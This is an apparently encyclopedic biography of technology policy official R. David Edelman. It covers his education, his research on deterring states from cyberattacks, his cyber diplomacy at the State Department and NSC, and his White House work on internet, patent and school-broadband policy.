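# R. David Edelman: from cyber diplomacy to the Obama White House and MIT

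## Who is R. David Edelman, and what did he study at Yale and Oxford?

R. David Edelman is an American technology policy official and scholar. He worked on cyber diplomacy at the State Department and the White House, advised President Barack Obama on economic and technology policy, and has been at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2017. He studies what might stop states from attacking one another through computer networks when an attack would benefit them.

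Most published accounts of his career are short biographies of the kind that speakers and fellows supply to their hosts. Brookings' *R. David Edelman*, the page that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, keeps on him as a nonresident senior fellow, lists his posts but dates hardly any of them. Put together with other accounts, the outline is:

- 2007: bachelor's degree from Yale.
- Before December 2010: analyst for Northeast Asia, then policy adviser on cyber affairs, at the State Department.
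- December 2010: director for international cyber policy at the National Security Council (NSC).
- 2012: senior adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).
- 2013: doctorate from Oxford.
- 2013 or 2014 (accounts differ) to January 2017: special assistant to the president, working on technology and the economy at the National Economic Council (NEC).
- March 2017: MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative, which joins computer science research to public policy.
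- 2024: publication of his book, *Rethinking Cyber Warfare*.

The NSC, a White House body with its own staff, coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. The NEC coordinates economic policy across government departments, and the OSTP advises the president on science and technology. Edelman therefore dealt with computer networks first as a security problem and later as part of the economy, and he thinks the two are hard to separate. In the MIT Center for International Studies' *précis Interview* (2019), he said that the US military's Cyber Command and people shopping on Amazon send their traffic over the same network infrastructure.

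### Yale

Edelman belonged to Yale College's class of 2007. When he ran for president of the Yale College Council, the student government, the Yale Daily News listed his major as ethics, politics and economics, a single interdisciplinary program. In January 2017 he told the paper that he had also majored in history, and that when he graduated he had planned to become a restaurant critic.

He spent three of his four college summers as an intern in Washington, where he noticed that students from places like Stanford and Princeton had organised talks and dinners, while Yale students had nothing similar. He proposed a programme for Yale students to Peter Salovey, then dean of Yale College, and Yale in Washington started in the summer of 2005. According to Yale Daily News' *D.C. summer program to offer networking activities* (2005), the first programme offered tours of the White House and the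 State Department and talks by the *New York Times* columnists Thomas Friedman and David Brooks. Edelman estimated that about 350 Yale students were in the capital each summer. Salovey called it an experimental year. The network was still running when Edelman left the White House twelve years later.

His record on the student council is more modest, and accounts of it differ. He lost his first election as a freshman and won a seat the next year. Within weeks he was working on the rules that restricted which dining halls students could use. David Litt, a fellow student backing him for president in Yale Daily News' *Endorsement R. David Edelman* (2005), wrote that a resolution by Edelman had ended the restrictions "for good". According to the paper's own candidate profile, he worked with the Council of Masters to lift them temporarily. He also e-mailed friends about the student health service,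 received 14 pages of mostly critical anecdotes within 12 hours, and began forming a committee to review the service. A rival for the presidency suggested that he lacked the years of council experience that help with controversial issues.

In 2017, Edelman told the Yale Daily News, half-jokingly, how his student years had prepared him for government. He said he had known exactly what a United Nations resolution looked like because it was identical to a Yale College Council resolution. He had also co-directed an improvised comedy group, the Ex!t Players, and after those shows he found briefing the president easy by comparison. He spoke more earnestly about humour itself, saying that being able to lighten a room and not taking himself too seriously was one of the few reasons he had lasted six years in the White House.

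### Oxford, and some dates that do not quite fit

At Oxford, Edelman took an MPhil (a master's degree) and a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD), both in international relations, with a scholarship from the university's Clarendon Fund. The university's archive dates his doctoral thesis, *Cyberattacks in international relations*, to 2013, when he was already working full-time in the White House.

The biographies do not give start or finish dates for his master's or doctorate. He graduated from Yale in 2007 and joined the NSC in December 2010. In the three and a half years between, he fitted in a master's course that normally takes two years, two jobs at the State Department, and whatever part of the doctorate he did in residence. He probably left Oxford around 2009 or 2010 with the thesis unfinished and completed it while in government, but this is an inference. The archive gives the thesis's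 publication date, which can be some time after the examination.

Other remarks suggest he started working in government earlier. In January 2017 he spoke of a "near-decade" of government work, which points to a start in 2007 or 2008, when he would have been a master's student. Brookings credits him with "over a decade", which would mean he started before he graduated. He also describes sitting in a US government meeting in 2008 when he explains how his book began. Internships or a part-time post could account for the discrepancy, but he has not explained it.

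### The thesis

The thesis is about restraint, meaning a state's choice not to use a weapon or tactic that would give it a military advantage. Edelman describes cyberattacks as coercive acts that disrupt or destroy the digital infrastructure states rely on. He thinks they could shift power between states, but only if states use them. He therefore asks which forces in the international system might restrain states from using cyberattacks even when doing so would benefit them.

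There was little history to answer the question with, so he reasons by analogy. He picks out the features of cyberattacks that matter, finds older weapons and tactics that share them, and examines how states came to accept, limit or forbid those. If the analogy is good, the forces that restrained the old weapon may restrain the new one. The conclusion depends on which features he treats as important. An attack that shuts down a city's water resembles poison gas, which international law bans, in its harm to civilians. It also resembles a naval blockade, which international law permits under conditions, because it cuts a society off from what it needs.

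Edelman tests three possible restraints in this way:

- *Rationalist deterrence*: a state that weighs gains against costs will not attack if it expects retaliation to cost it more than the attack brings in.
- *Jus ad bellum*: the law on when a state may resort to force at all. This bears on whether a cyberattack is "legal" in peacetime.
- *Jus in bello*: the law on conduct once a war has begun, including whom the fighting sides must spare. This bears on whether a cyberattack is "usable" in wartime.

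Edelman wrote that governments had made sweeping claims about which cyberattacks were acceptable without any formal analysis, and that scholars had mostly either advised a single state or kept to a narrow, literal reading of the law. He wanted to connect the law to how states actually decide, which meant also drawing on strategic studies and diplomatic history.

### From thesis to book

Oxford University Press published *Rethinking Cyber Warfare* (Edelman, 2024) eleven years after the thesis. The book keeps the three restraints in the same order, but now gives each two chapters. In the first, Edelman judges the restraint as it stands, and in the second he asks how states might build a better one. The two chapters on deterrence, for example, are titled "Evaluating Deterrence" and "Constructing Deterrence."

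Glenn Gerstell, general counsel of the National Security Agency from 2015 to 2020, quotes a fuller definition of a cyberattack than the one in Edelman's thesis abstract. According to his review in the national security news site *The Cipher Brief*, *What Drives — and Deters — Cyber Warfare?*, a cyberattack must be an act of coercion or sabotage that exploits security vulnerabilities in networked systems. It must also disrupt or destroy information infrastructure, or the critical infrastructure that depends on it, "to significant national security effect". This excludes spying and ordinary crime, which make up most of what newspapers call cyberattacks. Gerstell overlooks this distinction when he opens by calling cyberattacks "ubiquitous and constant", since they are rare by Edelman's definition. Edelman counts Russia's attack on Estonia, which began on 27 April 2007, as the first by a state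 that was meant to have a national security outcome.

When the MIT Center for International Studies asked him in 2019 what had inspired the book, he described the 2008 meeting, where he sat in a secure room while officials discussed whether the US government should go after a particular target by cyber means. Just under ten years later, he was in the same room as officials discussed the same question. Of the 30 people present, 29 were new, and they had learned little from the earlier decision. He called it "groundhog day for public policy".

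Edelman is the only source for the story, and he did not name the target. The timing is also a little odd, since he left the White House in January 2017, at most about nine years after any meeting in 2008. Either "just under 10 years" is imprecise or he went back as an outsider. He concluded that officials had by then worked out a vocabulary for rules in cyberspace, and that there was growing agreement on how law might apply, but that officials still had very little idea what practical effect the rules would have on a state that wanted to attack.

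### Why ordinary deterrence fails, and what structural deterrence adds

Deterrence works when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*, where *B* is what the attacker gains, *C* is the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker, and *p* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates. With nuclear weapons, *C* is so large that even a small *p* is enough.

Gerstell argues that deterrence fails in the cyber case because the calculation favors the attacker, who can do serious damage and live with the risk of being found out. The response will probably be a public denunciation, some sanctions or a cyberattack in return, and none of these hurts enough. In the passage Gerstell quotes, Edelman makes the stronger claim that cyberattacks take away states' ability to make meaningful calculations of this kind at all. If *p* and *C* are merely too low, a government can raise them with better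 detective work and harsher penalties, but if nobody can estimate them, a harsher threat may not change anyone's mind.

Edelman's 2019 remarks to the MIT Center for International Studies fit the stronger claim. He blamed how fast an attack lands and how long an attacker can prepare it. An intruder may sit in a network for a long time before doing any damage, which makes it hard to judge what the state behind the intrusion intends. He did not blame anonymity. Identifying an attacker can be "swift and surprising", he said, citing how quickly the US government named North Korea for the hack of Sony.

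He concludes in the book that cyber capabilities are "both poor deterrence and difficult to deter". Having cyber weapons does not deter others, and threats do not reliably deter those who have them. Building a matching arsenal, as states have done with conventional and nuclear arms, will therefore not be enough. He had said in 2019 that the belief that deterrence had worked rested on a limited number of data points. Having so few cases also limits how sure anyone can be that it has failed.

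Instead, he proposes structural deterrence, which states practise by "shaping the international environment through alliances and law to favor their strengths". In the thesis, he calls this a kind of "proto-competition", in which rivals compete over the setting for any later confrontation.

Gerstell uses China as an example. Suppose China is considering a cyberattack on one country. If that country stands alone, China has to consider only what the victim can do to it. But if the victim belongs to a wide group of democracies that have already agreed on what counts as an unlawful attack, the same operation endangers China's trade and political relations with all of them, as well as its standing with other countries. In the terms above, *C* has gone up through markets and alliances, where the democracies are strong, without anyone building a cyber weapon.

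The example is Gerstell's interpretation, and it shows how the mechanism would work, but not that China has ever held back because of it. The mechanism also requires an attacker with something to lose. North Korea, which Edelman put in "detention" alongside Russia in 2019, has very little trade with the West to lose.

### Law and shared ideas of humanity

Law contributes to structural deterrence by giving allies common ground for acting together, but Edelman considers it weaker as a restraint on its own. Little direct enforcement exists outside the United Nations, although Gerstell notes that even most authoritarian governments want to appear to comply. The larger problem is what Edelman calls "practical ambiguities". States disagree about when a cyberattack becomes an act of war that entitles the victim to respond with military force, and about what response is appropriate when a cyberattack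 has killed people. An attacker can act where the rules are unclear and argue about them afterwards. Edelman acknowledges that more developed law could help.

He puts most hope in "shared notions of humanity", the kind of feeling behind the bans on chemical and biological weapons and on land mines. He would start from a narrow agreement that already exists informally, that cyberattacks should not harm medical staff, rescue and civil defence workers, or the food and water that civilians need. Over many years, states would extend this into a firmer norm against cyberattacks. This might succeed where deterrence does not, because a government that finds a weapon unthinkable won't estimate *p* and *C* at all.

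The analogy may not carry over to cyberattacks. Gas injures people directly and visibly, while most cyberattacks disrupt services, and the harm to people comes later and is harder to trace. The precedents are also mixed. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 outlawed gas shells, but armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol against chemical warfare followed in 1925. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the 1997 treaty against land mines.

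### Reviews and objections

Gerstell finds the case against ordinary deterrence persuasive, and he calls the argument from humanity the book's most novel claim and potentially its most powerful. He expects military academies and universities to teach from the book. *The Cipher Brief* gave it the top rating of four trench coats. Gerstell's reservations are that the text is dense and long, at 340 pages, and that Edelman spends many of those pages explaining how he has organised the book. He thinks Edelman wrote it for academics and, "perhaps to a lesser extent", for serious policy makers.

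Academic reviewers seem to have taken a similar view. The publisher quotes *Survival*, a journal of strategic studies, as calling Edelman's book rigorous and best suited to academics. *Choice*, which reviews books for university libraries, recommended it and made a comparison, qualified by an "if", between those who now draft norms for cyber warfare and the early-twentieth-century scholars horrified by mustard gas. Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so they are a poor guide to any doubts the reviewers had.

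In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence* (2025), Pijpers and Arnold draw on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza to argue that cyber activities can produce deterrent effects, which contradicts the "poor deterrence" half of Edelman's formula. But they concede that the deterrent value of offensive cyber capabilities is ambiguous and hard to assess, so their disagreement with Edelman is narrower than it first appears.

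Policy writers now favor something close to structural deterrence. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends lawful and proportionate penalties, closer cooperation among allies, and regular public statements by each state of how it interprets international law, including where it thinks a "use of force" begins. The last proposal directly addresses the ambiguities Edelman complains of. But Hurel and Mott, in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, advise governments to balance clear signals with some strategic ambiguity about their red lines. An attacker who knows exactly where the line is can operate just below it. If they are right, some of the legal vagueness that Edelman considers a weakness is useful to the defender.

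The hardest objection for Edelman comes from *The Lawful Losers*, a 2025 article from the US Marine Corps University that compares the United States, Britain and Germany. *The Lawful Losers* argues that humanitarian law, the burden of proving who attacked, and uncertainty over legal thresholds put democracies at a structural disadvantage in cyberspace, because they obey the rules while their adversaries exploit the gaps. On that view, the restraint Edelman finds most promising would bind the states that least need it. Structural deterrence is the part of his theory that could answer this, because rule-breakers would lose trade and partners. But sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, so the answer holds only if the allies are willing to bear their share.

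## What did he do as a cyber diplomat at the State Department and the National Security Council?

While Edelman was writing a thesis on what might restrain states from cyberattacks, the government he worked for was arguing about the same question with Russia and China. He had started at the State Department as an analyst for Northeast Asia, and according to a biography in the business magazine Worth, he concentrated on technology issues in China and the Koreas.

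The Institute for Education, a Washington nonprofit that hosted him in November 2011, lists Brookings, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on terrorism and technology as earlier employers. These jobs were probably his college internships, and Brookings may be including the Senate ones in the "over a decade" it says he spent in government.

### Two offices with similar names

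He then moved to the department's Office of Cyber Affairs as a policy adviser. According to the Institute for Education, he worked there on diplomatic strategy, legal doctrine and talks with East Asian governments, and on speeches for Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, and her deputy James Steinberg. Brookings says he "helped found" the office.

Edelman's office at the State Department was older than the better-known Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues, which Clinton established in February 2011, two months after he had left for the White House. *Cyberspace* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch for Congress, placed the older office inside the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the department's own intelligence agency. The office's staff analysed intelligence and coordinated outreach to other countries on cybersecurity.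 Other bureaus dealt with telecommunications policy, cybercrime and NATO. Officials told GAO that they had begun a reorganisation but had not yet carried it out.

The Coordinator's office was presumably the result, since the State Department tasked it with "bringing together the many elements" that worked on cyber issues. It was in the secretary's office. Christopher Painter, the first coordinator, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2018) that it was the first of its kind in the world.

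As for the older office, GAO credits the intelligence bureau with drafting and negotiating a series of General Assembly resolutions on cybersecurity. The first, on the criminal misuse of information technology, dates from 2000, seven years before Edelman finished at Yale, so other people had long been doing the work. He may have helped turn it into an office with a name and a staff, but his White House biography and the Institute for Education list him only as a policy adviser there. The founding claim appears in later biographies.

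### An autumn at the United Nations

The Institute for Education also says he was chief American negotiator on internet issues at the United Nations "for the Fall of 2010", which is one session of the General Assembly. Later biographies don't mention that the job was limited to this period. Worth lists his subjects as cybersecurity, internet governance, broadband access and free expression, which the Assembly divided among several committees.

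The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, handled cyber weapons. Russia introduced a resolution on information security there in 1998 and every year afterwards. Maurer (2011), who traced the negotiations, describes Russia as seeking an arms control treaty for cyberspace. The United States came to hold that the laws on conventional weapons already covered what states did in cyberspace, and it wanted police forces to cooperate against crime. American officials also disliked a Russian proposal to ban "cyberterrorism", which they saw as a way to restrict political speech, and they doubted that a treaty would stop governments from using outsiders to do their hacking. China said fairly little in this committee.

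Some Americans thought the U.S. position was too rigid. Richard Clarke, who had turned down the Russian proposal during the Clinton administration, wrote in 2010 that the United States was blocking cyber arms control "almost single-handedly" and might want to reconsider.

Small groups of government experts tried to agree on wording outside the committee. The United Nations recorded in 2005 that the first group could not agree on a report. The second group produced one in July 2010, but the United States failed to win consensus that international law applies to behaviour in cyberspace, according to the Arms Control Association.

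American policy was already shifting by then. Speaking for the State Department in June 2010, Schneider proposed that the governments of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe start discussing how states should behave towards one another online (*Cyber Security Keynote Address*, 2010). That autumn the United States co-sponsored Russia's United Nations resolution for the first time. The 1998 version had asked states for their views on definitions and "international principles", which could have been first steps towards a treaty. In the 2010 version, member states agreed only to look further at "relevant international concepts", in ways that preserved the free flow of information.

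The Second Committee, which deals with economics, had to decide in the same months whether to renew the Internet Governance Forum. At this annual meeting, governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy as equals but make no decisions. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the forum, so the argument was about who would control it. Ermert (2010), in *Controversy Over New IGF Mandate, UN Role In Internet Governance*, reported that China had proposed a UN body to govern the internet, and that developing countries had apparently dropped the idea from their joint draft.

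China still wanted to pay for the Forum out of the UN's regular budget, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2010). Its delegate argued that poorer countries could not otherwise afford to take part. But governments vote on that budget, so the change would also have given them more control over a meeting they were supposed to share. The American delegate wanted to renew the Forum with all its participants on an equal footing. China's funding proposal had little support. In the United Nations' *Speakers in Second Committee, Discussing Information and Communications Technology for Development* (2010), the Swiss delegate counted only six of 124 consultation responses in favour of regular UN funding. In December the General Assembly renewed the Forum for five years.

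The American delegate at that meeting was John Sammis, not Edelman. This is only weak evidence against Edelman's claim, because the committee negotiated the wording in closed consultations, and the diplomat who reads out a statement is often not the specialist who negotiates the text. The Forum renewal is the negotiation most likely to have been his, since the dates and subject fit. He could also have worked on the First Committee resolution. He is less likely to have led for the United States in the expert group, which had finished by July. According to his MIT biography, the State Department gave him its Superior Honor Award for his UN work, so his superiors evidently thought well of that work.

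### The NSC and the missing strategy

In December 2010 Edelman became the first Director for International Cyber Policy on the NSC staff. He advised Howard Schmidt, the president's cybersecurity coordinator, on foreign policy and managed the international side of Schmidt's directorate. The Institute for Education's biography describes him as "reputedly" the youngest director in the council's history, and Brookings later made the same claim without the qualifier.

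GAO had reported that summer on the problems he would face. A committee of agencies had discussed international cyber policy since March 2009, but one department said it only kept members aware of one another's work and did not drive that work. The Federal Communications Commission had joined the meetings only in January 2010. The Defense Department had announced its new Cyber Command without coordinating with the State Department, and several foreign governments took this as a sign that the United States was militarising cyberspace. GAO also found no overall strategy, and asked for one with goals, supporting activities, time frames and measures of performance.

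### The International Strategy for Cyberspace

The White House published a strategy in May 2011. Its declared goal was an "open, interoperable, secure, and reliable" infrastructure that would support trade, international security and free expression. Its seven priorities were open markets, secure networks, law enforcement, military matters, internet governance, help for developing countries, and fundamental freedoms.

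The administration held that norms for cyberspace could build on existing international law rather than reinvent it. The principles that carried over were the right of self-defence, protection from crime, and respect for basic freedoms, property and privacy. The administration added duties specific to networks. States should keep the internet working as one global system, avoid arbitrarily cutting people off from it, secure their own infrastructure, and let companies and private groups share in governing it. These norms are voluntary, so a state that breaks one may lose standing and partners but will not be taken to court.

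In the blunter passage on self-defence, the administration wrote that certain hostile acts in cyberspace could lead it to act under its military alliances, and that it reserved the right to respond with all necessary means, including armed force. It promised to exhaust other options first whenever it could. It did not specify which acts would qualify, one of the ambiguities Edelman later complained about in his book.

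The document included the goals and activities GAO had asked for, but not the timetable or performance measures. In December 2015 Congress ordered a report on how the department was carrying out the document, and in the *Department of State International Cyberspace Policy Strategy* (2016), the department still organised its work around the 2011 priorities. It also noted that many foreign governments had since written strategies and appointed cyber coordinators of their own. Russia and China were not persuaded, and in September 2011 they and two Central Asian governments sent the UN a code of conduct for "information security". The State Department objected that the code would give each government total sovereignty over online content within its borders.

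The Institute for Education calls Edelman the "architect" of the strategy, and later accounts call him its primary author. He held the right job for that, since a White House strategy needs someone to draft it while the departments argue over the wording. But President Obama's 2009 review of cyber policy had already called for an international framework, and in July 2010 officials from State and Defense told GAO that work on the strategy was under way. GAO saw no evidence of that work, so perhaps little had been done by the time Edelman arrived in December, five months before publication.

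Edelman also had senior colleagues. Schmidt ran the directorate, and Painter told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had been the NSC's senior director for cybersecurity policy before becoming coordinator. Edelman was probably the main drafter of the final text, possibly building on his work at the State Department, but "architect" gives him too much credit for the ideas. His White House biography, the one colleagues are most likely to have checked, doesn't mention his authorship.

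### India and Russia

Biographies also credit Edelman with putting cyber issues on the agenda between the United States and India in 2011, after nearly a decade of silence. India mattered because it had not settled on a side on cyber norms. At the UN in October 2010, its delegate called cyberattacks a grave threat and asked governments to work together. But five years later, when Congress asked for an explanation of other countries' alternative ideas about norms, it still listed India with China, Russia and Brazil. In July 2011 the American and Indian governments signed a memorandum on cooperation between their computer emergency teams, which respond to attacks on networks.

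The two countries had gone without cyber talks for less time than the biographies suggest. They had started a cybersecurity forum in 2001, and it broke down in 2006 over an espionage case. The State Department led the broader cyber dialogue that followed, so Edelman probably coordinated the American side from the White House.

The dates are a bigger problem for the Russian claim. In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three channels for use in a cyber crisis. The two countries' emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Officials could send questions and warnings through the centres that already handled nuclear notifications. The White House cybersecurity coordinator would have a secure telephone line to his counterpart in Moscow. If American engineers found destructive code in a power network and traced it to computers in Russia, it might have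 come from the Russian state, from criminals, or from a third country that wanted to start a fight. A quick call would give Moscow a chance to deny it and help, or to stop. Such measures matter more here than with missiles because, as the State Department put it, outsiders cannot see or count cyber weapons.

Edelman is supposed to have overseen this addition to the Moscow-Washington hotline, but he had moved to the OSTP in 2012. He may well have worked on its early stages, because he was Schmidt's foreign policy adviser when Schmidt met his Russian counterpart in Washington in June 2011. The two sides planned to have much the same channels running by the end of that year. Edelman could therefore have helped design them, and other people could have finished the negotiation. The United States later suspended its wider bilateral cyber dialogue with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine that began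 in 2014.

### Why China and Russia might accept limits

Soon after leaving government, Edelman discussed China's and Russia's motives in a March 2017 Washington Post interview, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *What former Obama technology adviser says about on robots, jobs and cyberwarfare*. He attributed China's attitude to "profound insecurity". He thought Chinese leaders feared something close to mutually assured destruction, and so wanted limits wherever they would give up little by accepting them. For example, China operates the Three Gorges Dam and would benefit from a rule against attacking dams, which he said Chinese officials had occasionally told the Americans. He attributed Russia's attitude to its long tradition of negotiating with the United States about difficult issues, including nuclear weapons.

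The interviewer also asked about a proposal from Microsoft's lawyers for a Geneva Convention on cyberwarfare. Edelman did not predict one, but he warned that Asian and Pacific countries could write a regional treaty without the United States. He said that if the United States withdrew from such talks, it would lose its say in them but would not stop them.

His account explains why the two governments agreed to rules for cyberspace. In 2013 a UN expert group that included both agreed that international law applies there, which the Americans had failed to get accepted three years earlier. In 2015 another group added voluntary peacetime norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. But a government can sincerely want its own infrastructure left alone and still prepare to attack another country's. Five months after the 2015 report, hackers whom the American government later identified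 as Russian military officers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. Russia could say that the norm covers only peacetime, but it denied fighting a war there. In 2024 American agencies reported that China's hackers had established access to US power and water networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis.

The next expert group collapsed in June 2017, and the American delegate told the State Department's partners that their work had been "in vain". That same year Secretary of State Rex Tillerson merged the Coordinator's office into the economic bureau, according to Politico Pro's *The State Department’s Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*. Both efforts recovered. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and the State Department opened a full cyber bureau in 2022. In July 2025 governments agreed on a permanent UN forum to continue the talks. Russia has obtained a binding UN convention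 on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, but no treaty on cyber weapons. How the State Department should organise its cyber work is again an open question. It has launched a Bureau of Emerging Threats whose remit includes cyberattacks, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. In Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026), a former official warned that the new bureau may conflict with the existing structure.

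## What did he work on as Obama's adviser on economic and technology policy?

After Edelman left the NSC in 2012, one of the first subjects he worked on was international internet policy, which he already knew. That December, governments met in Dubai to update a telecommunications treaty, and some of them wanted it to cover the internet. In a White House post that he signed as "Senior Advisor for Internet Policy", Edelman and two colleagues wrote that the administration would not support a treaty that legitimised more state control over online content. They also argued that competitive markets had brought mobile phones to most of the world. Later that week, the United States refused to sign the treaty. Within a few months Edelman was writing about mobile phone contracts, and soon after about patents and school internet connections.

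His full title was senior adviser for internet, innovation and privacy. According to his White House biography, he worked for both the OSTP and the NEC from 2012, though later lists of his posts suggest that he moved from the first to the second.

His promotion to special assistant to the president is harder to date. Some accounts put it in October 2013 and others in 2014, but he signed a White House post as senior adviser on 28 July 2014 and introduced himself to Reddit users by that title on 10 November. By 29 June 2015 he was signing as special assistant. Princeton SPIA's *Up to the Minute* (2015), a notice for a talk on 27 April that year, still gives the old title, though hosts often print out-of-date biographies. He was most likely promoted in the first half of 2015, though the last weeks of 2014 are just possible. His duties may have changed in October 2013 without a change of title.

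### A job without regulatory power

Edelman could not make rules under either title. An adviser in his position gets departments to agree on a policy, drafts options for the president and writes public statements. He then presses whoever has the legal authority to act.

In 2015 the administration set up the Broadband Opportunity Council, in which 25 agencies looked for ways to support broadband through programmes they already ran. Some, like the Department of Housing and Urban Development, had never thought of broadband as their business. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, jointly led the council. In NTIA's *Keynote Remarks* (2015), its chief of staff, Glenn Reynolds, credited Edelman with pushing everyone to finish the council's report and with doing the "blocking and tackling" when they needed help. Reynolds was introducing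 Edelman to an audience, so some praise was to be expected, but his was unusually specific.

Edelman worked on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, although the decision belonged to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the FCC later quoted, he and his colleague Tom Power held dozens of meetings with companies such as Etsy and Kickstarter, "acting like a parallel version of the FCC". On 10 November 2014 Obama publicly urged the commission to regulate broadband under the law written for telephone companies.

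Edelman took questions on Reddit that afternoon, in *I am R. David Edelman*. He said that the FCC would decide independently and that his job was to lay out the president's vision. Asked for the best argument against net neutrality, he said that providers in a truly competitive market might offer different priority packages, perhaps one for gamers, but that American broadband was not competitive enough for this. The FCC adopted rules much like Obama's in February 2015. It repealed them in 2017 under a new chairman, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an attempt to restore them.

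### Unlocking mobile phones

American carriers used to sell most phones with software that locked them to one network. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including phone software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years and had granted one for unlocking phones. Granick (2013) explained in *White House in Favor of Phone Unlocking! Now What?* that he let it lapse in October 2012. From 26 January 2013, anyone who bought a new phone needed the carrier's permission to unlock it, even after the contract had ended.

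Opponents started a petition on We the People, the White House's petition site. In the text reprinted by MacDailyNews (2013), they complained that travellers would have to pay exorbitant roaming fees and that locked phones would lose resale value. They wanted the White House to ask the Librarian to reverse the decision or, failing that, to back a law making unlocking permanently legal. The White House had recently raised the threshold for a reply to 100,000 signatures. More than 114,000 people signed, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Can the FCC Comply with the President's Call for Legalization* (2013).

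Edelman posted the reply, titled "It's Time to Legalize Cell Phone Unlocking", under his own name on 4 March 2013. The White House could not overrule the Librarian, who belongs to the legislative branch, and Edelman wrote that it respected the Librarian's process. He proposed bypassing that process through a change in the law and action by the FCC and the carriers. The carriers agreed to voluntary unlocking rules, Congress passed a bill in July 2014, and Obama signed it on 1 August.

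The new law gave the petitioners less than they had asked for. It restored the old exemption and left later renewals to the Librarian, who has kept granting them. Edelman told Reddit users that the subject "wasn't on anyone's radar screens" before the petition. By his account, the petitioners raised the problem and his office worked out how to fix it. His role in this is better documented than any of his other White House work.

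### Patent lawsuits

A company that makes nothing can buy a patent and demand payment from businesses that may be infringing it. Suppose it asks a small software firm for $100,000, and fighting the case would cost $1 million. The firm will probably pay even if it thinks a court would find the patent invalid. Critics call companies that make their money this way patent trolls.

In June 2013 the White House reported that such companies' share of patent suits had risen from 29% to 62% in two years. It announced five measures it could take alone and asked Congress for seven changes to the law. For example, the Patent Office would train its examiners to look harder at vague software claims and would try to make patent owners disclose who was really behind them.

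Some accounts say that Edelman led the White House task force on the subject. He described his role more modestly on Reddit. He said that policy staff had been studying the problem before most people were talking about it, and that Obama gave a "pretty forward-leaning answer" about patent trolls in an online video chat in February 2013. At the president's direction, he said, "we ran a process" that led to the announcements. He did not say who "we" were, but high-tech intellectual property was in his portfolio, so he may well have run that process.

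The House of Representatives passed a bill against abusive patent suits in December 2013 by 325 votes to 91, but the Senate dropped its version in May 2014. That November, Edelman still hoped for a law the next year because he thought the problem could not be fully solved without one. Congress never passed one. The Supreme Court probably did more than the White House to curb such suits when it ruled in June 2014, in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, that putting an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. Defendants could then get many weak software patents thrown out early and cheaply.

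### ConnectED and the 99% figure

The average American school had about the same internet connection as the average home but served 200 times as many users, according to the White House's *ConnectED* (2013). Edelman later wrote that the idea for ConnectED came from a chance hallway meeting in late 2012, when White House technology and education staff realised the same problem had been bothering them all. In June 2013 Obama set a goal of connecting 99% of students to fast broadband and wireless within five years.

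The White House had no money of its own for this, but the FCC had its E-Rate programme, which subsidises internet connections for schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay for it, mostly by passing the cost on to their customers. Edelman said in his 2015 talk that the programme dated from the Clinton years and was designed around a single computer lab, so a school might have a good line to the building but no Wi-Fi in the classrooms. The FCC rewrote the rules, and he credited it with $8 billion in new funding. Private companies promised another $2 billion in free technology and training. Later accounts describe ConnectED as a $10 billion programme, so about four-fifths of the money came through the FCC, which the president does not control.

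The White House set the target, asked the FCC to act and persuaded companies and school districts to join in. By December 2016, more than 3,100 superintendents had signed the White House's pledge to move to digital learning, according to EdSurge's *Looking Back on Three Years of the ConnectED Initiative* (2016). EdSurge also reviewed what the companies had done and remarked that promising and delivering "aren't always one and the same".

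The Institute for Education's *Artificial Intelligence in Human Context* calls Edelman the "chief architect" of ConnectED and says that the programme raised broadband access in public school districts from 33% to 99%. Edelman founded the institute's AI programme, so this is not an independent assessment.

The lower figure is roughly right. The Benton Institute's *Connecting the Pieces to Prepare America's Schools for 21st Century Learning* cites a contemporary analysis in which 63% of public schools lacked adequate broadband and 37% had it. In 2015 Edelman rounded the 63% to two-thirds, which he applied once to classrooms and once to schools. The biography apparently applies the remaining third to districts, which are a different unit, since one large district can contain hundreds of schools. EducationSuperHighway, a nonprofit that tracked school connections, did count districts and found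 that 30% met the FCC's minimum speed in 2013.

The 99% figure is also accurate, but EducationSuperHighway reported it in 2019, more than two years after Edelman left government. When Obama's term ended, the figure was 88%. The minimum speed was a modest 100 kilobits per second per student. The FCC kept funding the connections under Obama's successor, and states and districts paid for part of the work.

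Whether Edelman was the programme's "chief architect" is harder to judge. He was evidently there at the beginning and became one of its main public voices. But by his own account, two teams had the same idea, and in February 2016 he wrote that a colleague, Colin Rogister, "helps lead" the programme.

### Privacy Shield

European Union law restricts companies from sending personal data to countries that protect it less well. Since 2000, companies had used an arrangement called Safe Harbour to send data to the United States. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, struck it down in October 2015, after Edward Snowden disclosed details of American surveillance and an Austrian campaigner, Max Schrems, filed a complaint against Facebook.

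Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in July 2016. An American company could promise the Commerce Department that it would follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission could punish it for breaking the promise. But Safe Harbour had failed largely because of US government spying, which a company's promises could not limit, so American intelligence officials gave written assurances about how they collected data. The State Department also appointed an ombudsperson to handle complaints from Europeans.

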